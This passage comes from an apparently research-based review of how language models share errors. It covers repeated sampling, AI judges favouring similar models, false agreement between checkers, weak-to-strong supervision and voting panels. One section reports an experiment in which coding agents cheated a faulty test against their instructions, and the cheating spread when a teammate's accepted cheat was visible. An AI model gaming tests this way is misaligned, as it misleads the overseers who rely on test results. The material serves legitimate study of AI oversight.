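The paraphrase study and the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues count how often answers change across all questions. Larger models are steadier by that measure, which is the right one for a user who wants to know how likely an answer is to change. Hägele and colleagues instead measure variance as a share of error. That share can rise even while systematic and random errors both become rarer, so the two findings are compatible.

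The study of self-consistent errors seems harder to reconcile with the findings of Hägele and colleagues. If errors that change become less common and repeated ones stay level, random errors make up a smaller share of the total, and error-incoherence should fall. Hägele and colleagues found such a fall on easy questions. The self-consistency study's questions, from SciQ and TriviaQA, mostly test factual recall and take little reasoning, so the two studies may agree where their questions are similar.

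The difference on hard questions may come from the kind of mistake. A model that has learned a false fact is likely to repeat it, but in a long calculation it can slip at a different step each time and reach a different wrong result. Ding found that even confident errors on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, often had no single stable wrong answer. Larger models may also know the right method for more of the hard problems, which would make slips a larger share of their errors. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by measuring both kinds of error in the same models on recall and reasoning questions of equal difficulty.

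Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer, but Althoubi found that wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. These results are compatible because Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts by models that were already reasoning, while Althoubi compared answers with and without reasoning.

### What asking again can remove

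Averaging over repeated attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by having o4-mini attempt every GPQA question 320 times. When they averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging 16 attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.03 but leave the bias term at 0.72.

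Someone who needs a single answer from several attempts usually takes the most common one, but this can make errors more likely. The model in the example is right 40% of the time, but the majority of nine attempts would be right only about 27% of the time. If the model were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 73% of the time. Taking the most common answer therefore tends to reduce errors if the model gives the right answer most often, and to increase them if it gives a wrong answer more often.

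In Althoubi's tests, models attempted each problem eight times. Fewer than half of the attempts were right on an average of 37% of problems for models without reasoning and 14% for reasoning models. On these problems, the most common answer was still right about 14% of the time for models without reasoning and 10% for reasoning models, because the wrong answers sometimes varied so much that none was as common as the right one. When most attempts were right, voting almost never produced a wrong answer. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors that a single attempt would make, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test was significantly better than a simple majority.

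Varying the prompt as well as the random sampling can remove some errors that would otherwise look fixed, such as a preference for the second option, but rewording a question can also add errors. When Faghih and colleagues had seven models each reword SimpleQA questions before answering them, six gave slightly more correct answers, but most of them also attempted many more questions and got them wrong. For Qwen3 8B, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and incorrect ones from 48.3% to 76.3%.

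Repeated attempts are also of little use once a model has acted. A majority vote can keep an agent from deleting the wrong files only if the agent makes several plans and compares them before it acts.

Detecting an error that persists through both resampling and rewording requires evidence from outside the model, such as a calculation, a reliable source or a different model. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. This is encouraging for using a second model as a check, but models share many errors in other tests, and a second model can accept a wrong answer that it would not have given itself.

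## One model checking another

Language models now do a lot of checking that people once did. An AI judge is a model that grades or checks another model's output. It may score a test, filter training data, supply the reward that trains another model, or watch a deployed system for mistakes. Often nobody checks the judge. If it shares a mistake with the model it is checking, it accepts the mistake as correct, which raises that model's score.

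### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues measured this with nine judges and 39 models. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options and had every model answer each one twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge, the same measure of shared mistakes that rises with capability. Each judge marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the official answers. A model's score from a judge was the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

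All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is justified, because accurate models should score well and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Of two equally accurate models, the one whose CAPA with the judge was 0.1 higher scored about 4 to 11 percentage points higher.

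The effect was mostly weaker for larger judges and weakest for Llama 3.3 70B. But each judge graded only 38 or 39 models, and the 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B's correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.60, so it is hard to say which judges are really less affected.

In one case the weaker model got the higher score. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen had been right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and the Llama 51%. Part of the small Qwen's lead may reflect better answers, because Qwen2.5 models did unusually well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results. The same problem affects the control for accuracy, which used the multiple-choice results and not the answers the judges read. This problem probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the Llama judges showed the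 effect about as strongly as the Qwen judges did.

Goel and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with those of five models that had the official answers. Most judges ranked the models roughly correctly but accepted too many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted too many even from weak models. Qwen2.5-72B was much better at rejecting weak models' wrong answers, but it too became too lenient as the models it graded became stronger and more similar to it.

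### How a judge's mistakes change the scores

Kim and colleagues studied a simpler kind of judging, in which one model's multiple-choice answers replace the answer key. The model being graded gains a point whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. It loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. So:

inflation = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share that only the graded model gets right)

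Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and it grades a weaker model and a stronger one. When the judge and either model both miss a question, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Right together with the judge | 55% | 77% |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 5% | 13% |
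| Same wrong answer as the judge | 9% | 4% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 81% |

The weaker model gains 4 points and the stronger one loses 9, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 17. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some judges also gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

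A judge of this kind inevitably underrates better models, and even a perfect model would score only 80% here. But it overrates weaker models only when they share enough of its mistakes. If the weaker model's errors were independent of the judge's and the questions had four options, they would give the same wrong answer less than 3% of the time, and the judge would put the model's accuracy at about 51%, below the true 60%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against real answers, since the size of the error depends on both.

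The same arithmetic may explain much of what Goel and colleagues found. If each judge had accepted only answers that matched its own, a model's score would have been its observed overlap with the judge, which is a term in the formula for CAPA. For models of equal accuracy, that overlap rises with CAPA, so more similar models would have scored higher even without favouritism. But the judges also read the models' explanations, so a familiar way of writing or reasoning could have influenced them too.

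### Preference or shared mistakes

Many researchers have reported that language models used as judges favour their own answers or those of related models. Correcting a judge's scores requires knowing why. Rewriting the answers before grading might remove a bias that comes from style, but not one that comes from a shared false belief.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge often votes for its own wrong answer on questions it can't solve, where it may be guessing. The paper proposes measuring how often the judge votes for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

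Results from newer models depend heavily on such controls. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores ten judges gave their own output and other models' output. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own output significantly higher, by up to 1.09 points. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower, and the other five showed no clear difference. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges favored related models, after subtracting human ratings of the same answers and whatever all the other judges agreed on. The remaining preference was within 0.04 standard deviations of zero for all three model families.

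Other studies still find a preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusted for answer quality and found a bias towards the judge's own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Points and ranks gave different results for one judge, Terra, which gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, probably because it marked everyone strictly.

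A gap of this kind can arise even if a model doesn't favor answers for being its own. A model that has learned something false will write a wrong answer and then, as judge, approve it, while a judge that hasn't learned the same falsehood will mark it down. Self-preference may therefore partly be an extreme case of shared error, in which the judge and the author have learned all the same falsehoods because they are the same model.

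A judge can also repeat the mistakes of the model it replaces without resembling that model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of these cheaper judges, even when they reasoned at length. But an "error" here means a departure from human ratings, and the paper acknowledges that some may come from unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the raters.

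### When two checkers accept the same false claim

One model's judging of another is hard to analyse because the model being checked chooses what to say. Gorbett and colleagues therefore studied a simpler case, where two models separately judge the same fixed claims. A person can review the claims on which the models disagree, but nothing flags a false claim that both accept. This kind of error is called false agreement.

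Three numbers determine how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts, and let ρ (rho) be the error correlation, the correlation between their records of right and wrong on those claims. Then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance. The rest is the overlap that correlation adds.

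Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims (0.10 × 0.05). A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds about 2 percentage points (0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95)), for a total of about 2.5%. The total can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5% of false claims.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better checker's mistakes that disagreement exposes |
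|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

False agreement can therefore vary tenfold while both checkers' accuracy stays the same. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes false agreement about five times as common as with independent errors. At that correlation, the second checker exposes only half of the better one's mistakes.

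The formula also shows why a more independent checker isn't always better. Replacing the 5% checker with one that accepts 15% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first model gives a false agreement rate of about 2.6%, slightly higher than before.

### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

Using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, and people who rely on AI judges usually don't. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the overlap without this knowledge, by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a checker that accepts both has made a mistake. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement,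 and Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

For example, suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, although the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller". These answers are consistent and would be correct if "larger" were true, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can tell whether the checkers are right or wrong.

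The floor is therefore least informative for checkers that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones most people would want to use. It also holds only if the two claims in each pair can't both be true. Otherwise, a checker can accept both without making a mistake.

Older statistical methods estimate each checker's error rate from how often the checkers agree. They assume that the checkers' mistakes are independent, so shared mistakes look like correct answers. On a set of film reviews, the actual rate of false agreement was above one such method's upper limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

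### Results for 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. The sets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. They measured each model's judgments in two ways, from its yes-or-no answers and from linear probes on its internal activity.

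The models answered "yes" far too readily. On average, two models' unadjusted answers both accepted 30.2% of false claims. For a fairer comparison, the researchers set a stricter threshold, so that each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table splits the remaining shared errors into the two parts of the formula, for probes based on the difference between a model's average activity on true and on false claims.

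| | Yes-or-no answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Overlap added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Using probes to read the models' internal activity reduced false agreement by about a third, almost entirely because the probes made fewer mistakes rather than because their mistakes were more independent. With probes fitted by logistic regression, false agreement similarly fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, and the part due to correlation hardly changed. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, since they learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the better one's mistakes.

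The floor worked much better for some checkers than for others. Depending on the set of claims, the stricter threshold accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between models' answers and 5% to 77% of the false agreement between probes. The 5% came from the questions about a passage, where both probes got the whole pair the wrong way round in 73% of the false agreements.

On the three sets with longer texts, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, compared with under 3% on the simple facts. Agreement between two models is therefore decent evidence for some kinds of claim but poor evidence for others. Without labels, the floor on the false share was only 2% to 11% for the longer texts.

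A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company or model family. This lowered the error correlation between probes but barely changed false agreement. With the probes in the table, false agreement was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With logistic probes, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it by about a quarter removes roughly one percentage point at best. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a second checker would learn far more by testing the pair on the kind of claims it will judge than by looking up who made the models.

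These figures come from tests on fixed claims, with the models' reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing, but they did not test this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the overlap in a larger group and found that nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Finding the shared errors

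Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the two models' internal activity to rank the claims that both probes had accepted, so that reviewers could check the most suspicious ones first. The table shows how often each method rated a false claim as more suspicious than a true one (0.5 is chance).

| Ranking method | Labels it needs | Average-based probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, tested on the set it learned from | From the same set | 0.82 | 0.73 |
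| Detector, tested on a new set | From other sets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | None beyond the probes' own | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector worked fairly well on the kinds of claims it was trained on and much worse on new ones. On simple facts, the top tenth of its list contained 78% of the false agreements when it was trained on similar facts, but 38% when it was trained on the other four sets. In 67 of 428 tests on new sets with average-based probes, its ranking was worse than chance. Reviewing claims in order of the less certain probe's confidence, lowest first, was more reliable and required no examples of shared errors.

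A detector that used both models' activity did no better than one that used only one model's. A probe trained to separate true claims from false ones did better than either, with a score of 0.90. The shared errors in these tests apparently had no distinctive signature, and a more accurate checker was the best way to find them.

### Training on another model's labels

A shared error can do more lasting harm when one model's verdicts become another's training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment while at OpenAI. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they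 also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. A student that copied all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, would recover none of the gap, because it would also be right 60% of the time.

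The students, from the GPT-4 family of the time, almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like real supervision.

Goel and colleagues used the same kind of experiment to test whether students learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The supervisors averaged 79.2% because they had already learned the tasks. Strong models trained on correct answers averaged 86.3%.

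Students gained more on tasks where their errors had less in common with their supervisor's. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so that difference explains much of the original correlation. Some useful knowledge seemed to pass from the supervisor to the student. When the supervisor was right and even the strong model trained on correct answers was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Part of that may be ordinary variation between two training runs, especially as the tasks have few possible answers. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

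A theoretical argument for the same idea comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For a simple class of students, they show that the supervisor's error has two parts, one that the student can represent and so learns, and one that it can't represent and so filters out. Only the part it learns does any damage:

student's error = error that remains even with correct labels + supervisor's error that the student learns

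In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not show which supervisor is better for the student, because disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not what they have in common. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to identify the better one. The proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which is not true of a fully retrained language model.

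Weak-to-strong training is still unreliable. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that with the plain method, the student often performs worse than its supervisors when later data differ from the training data. Several newer methods, including the one in *Trust Functions* (2026), estimate which of the supervisor's labels are reliable.

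The largest reported gain came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The supervisor and student were both small models, and the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

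One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, gave more weight to a label when it matched a signal from the student's own internal activity. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes that only the supervisor makes, but it can't remove mistakes that the student also makes, because the student's signal then matches the wrong label.

### How far students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured this copying directly. If a student copied none of its supervisor's mistakes, the two could agree no more often than the supervisor was right. With plain training, they often agreed more often than the supervisor was right, so the students must have learned some of the mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the wrong labels.

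Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is consistent with the finding that stronger models share more errors, because that finding compares models of similar ability, while here the supervisor stayed the same as the student grew, so the two became less alike. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding students for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

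The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, students learned the real pattern and became much more accurate than their labels. When the errors followed a rule students could easily reproduce, they learned the rule and hardly improved on the supervisor. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and rewarding confidence raised it to only about 5%.

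Burns and colleagues see an important difference between their experiments and supervision by people. Their student models were unlikely to have learned the habits of a small language model, but a model trained on human writing has seen an enormous number of human mistakes. A human supervisor's errors may be much easier for it to reproduce, so it may learn them more completely. Burns and colleagues suggest that having third graders write the labels would be one way to test this.

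## Panels of models that vote

A single checker may share the mistakes of the model it checks, and one remedy is to ask several models and follow the majority. Developers use such panels to grade answers, label data and monitor other models. The argument for majority voting is much older than computers, and it depends on the voters' errors being independent.

The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument for majority voting, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, regardless of whether the others are right. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three,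 90% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 25.

*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that voting in secret doesn't make jurors' errors independent. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead most of them. Each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right, and adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely.

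Even a small share of misleading questions limits how accurate voting can be. Suppose each member is right 75% of the time on nine tenths of the questions but only 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of about 70%. The majority vote of a very large group will be right on nearly all of the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy settles at about 90%. Language models that learned from much of the same text can be misled on the same questions, much like jurors who heard the same witness.

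### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how far a panel of models falls short of Condorcet's ideal. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The test was fairly hard, because the people labelling them disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs. The judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time.

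The error correlation between two judges averaged 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics. Averaging k independent votes divides their random variation by k. If the errors have an average correlation ρ, the variation shrinks less, and the panel carries only as much information as this many independent voters:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

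For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, here about 2.6, so adding judges with the same correlation could never bring the total to three independent votes. Five of the nine judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if each judge had kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently. The table includes two similar tests, SNLI (another set of sentence pairs) and AlphaNLI (which of two explanations better fits a story), as well as RewardBench (which of two answers to a prompt is better).

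| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

In the main test, the panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted and beat the best single judge by two items in a thousand. In the other three tests, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the best judge can't be identified without labelled items and differed between tests. Qwen3-32B did best in the main test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI and RewardBench.

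Some items are harder than others, so the simulation used a separate error rate for each of three levels of disagreement among people. These differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% when the simulation used ten levels. But disagreement among people only roughly predicts which items models get wrong, so shared difficulty may explain more of the gap than these figures suggest.

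More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and also weighting judges by their measured accuracy. These methods closed at best about a tenth of the gap. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed a fifth of it on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That claim is a little too strong, because all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test. At least one judge had the right label on the other 949, but it was not clear from the votes which one.

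Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number of votes close to 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Departures from the human majority

On the sentence pairs and the stories, "correct" means the label that most people chose, so the judges' shared errors are departures from the human majority and need not be mistakes in logic. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most and only five from the third on which they agreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong label, so many of these errors were not alien.

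The judges did share a marked tendency to see contradictions where most people saw none. This accounted for about half of the 51 errors, although only 16.5% of the pairs are contradictions. Ambiguous sentences also can't explain the result for RewardBench, which has fixed answers and the lowest effective number of votes in the table.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 5.79 effective votes in the main test, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated this panel by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled labels of all the annotators. By the same formula, nine such voters would be worth about 5.5 effective votes in the main test, so the difference in panel size matters little.

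A bigger problem for this comparison is that the same people's majority defines the right answer, so any mistake that most of them share counts as correct. This limits how strongly people's errors can correlate, but not how strongly models' errors can. The figures show that models miss the human majority's label together more often than people do, but not that people's errors would be more independent than models' errors on questions whose answers don't depend on human opinion.

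Later in 2026, Li, Yu and Li repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same three kinds of item (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). The effective number of votes was between 1.97 and 2.23, no higher than with nine models. They also measured how well the split in the panel's votes matched the split in people's labels, for instance 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third. By this measure, the 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people.

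### Questions that every model gets wrong

The effective number of votes summarizes how much a panel's errors overlap, but it doesn't show how much the panel could gain from a better way of combining answers. A vote can't produce the right answer if no member gives it. Nor can a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. Their accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model in the group gets wrong. So the most they can add to the best single model is:

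largest possible gain = (1 − all-wrong rate) − accuracy of the best model

Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, where models write out their own answers to competition problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A perfect router could therefore have beaten the best model by 11.2 percentage points.

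Chen proves that for three or more models, the average error correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. People who combine models usually look at this average. Two made-up panels, each with models A, B and C, show why it isn't enough to determine that rate.

| Question | Models wrong in the red panel | Models wrong in the blue panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
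| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. All the error correlations are zero, and the effective number of votes is three. Yet the all-wrong rate is 25% for the red panel and zero for the blue one. If each question has only two options, a majority vote gets three questions right with the red panel and only one with the blue. A low all-wrong rate leaves room for improvement, but voting may not produce any.

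On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The predictions were accurate for pairs of models and got worse as Chen added more, probably because there are some problems that no model gets right. If 5% of problems are like this, adding models can't lower the rate below 5%, however weakly the models' other errors are correlated.

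The 5.2% comes from 17 problems out of 330, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The predicted 2.3% corresponds to about eight problems, so the discrepancy would disappear if nine of the 17 official answers were wrong. Chen found similar discrepancies on a harder set of mathematics problems, where every model failed on 13 of 298, and in programming, where all 18 models failed on 5 of 63. These numbers are also small, but they make it less likely that a few wrong official answers explain all the discrepancies.

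Joint failures also depend on the answer format. Chen asked the same science questions with and without answer options. Joint failures largely disappeared when the models could see the options and some could guess right.

Lucky guesses raise the limit on a panel's accuracy without helping anyone find the right answer. Chen tested four routers on a mixture of easier questions, where a perfect router would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best model. None clearly beat the best model alone. One router, GPT-5-mini with a short description of each model's strengths, chose that model for every question.

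### The same wrong option in Colombian law

Results are similar on specialized questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

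The 87% may overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are tempting, and if the average includes questions that only one model missed, each of those counts as perfect agreement. Still, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes, whatever the reason.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. The number can't support that conclusion, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

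The five questions that every model missed also reveal little about legal knowledge. One relied on a document that wasn't available to the models, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models chose a specific option. The share of questions that every model gets wrong is hard to interpret without reading those questions.

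Voting was still useful. The majority vote was about ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. Someone who couldn't tell which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The vote was less accurate than Gemini partly because it gave equal weight to models with accuracies as low as 0.577.

### Estimates that err in the same direction

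Numerical estimates can be combined by averaging instead of voting, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tests averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 of these problems in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model.

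Such answers can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the researchers averaged them on a logarithmic scale, where an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and three copies answer 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000. Their average on this scale is about 31,000, no better than a typical single answer. Averaging removes the scatter but not the bias, as with repeated attempts at an exam question.

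In the median model, the error that all copies shared on a question made up about 91% of the variation in error. Thirty copies were therefore worth 1.10 independent answers by the formula for effective votes, 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906). The typical error of a team of 30 was only 1.7% smaller than that of a single copy. If the models had been equally likely to err in either direction on each question, it would have been at least 74% smaller.

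Discussion made the answers more alike but hardly more accurate. In teams of five, members saw each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved just as much. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

Different models also shared much of the error. All 15 overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. People's judgements of size also drift towards the middle, so this part of the error may be humanlike, but it explained only about a sixth of the error the copies shared. Faulty official answers don't seem to be the main cause either, since removing the questions whose official answers looked suspicious made little difference.

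These models had little room to reason, and the study included none of the leading commercial ones. Averaging should help more where a model's answers vary widely around the truth. In a small test on counting objects in containers, one model's error fell by 21.7% in a group of 30.

### Dependence that arises through contact

The models in these tests mostly worked separately, so the correlation between their errors came from what they had learned or from the questions. Agents that work together can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. This rose to 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but was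 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. But the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Even so, they show that agents whose errors look nearly independent when tested alone may fail together once they can read each other's work.

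### Where diverse panels help

Panels can improve on their members, especially when the members are about equally accurate. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same one. When models were grouped without matching their accuracy, voting did harm. Across all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models, the majority was on average ten points less accurate than the trio's best member on difficult questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

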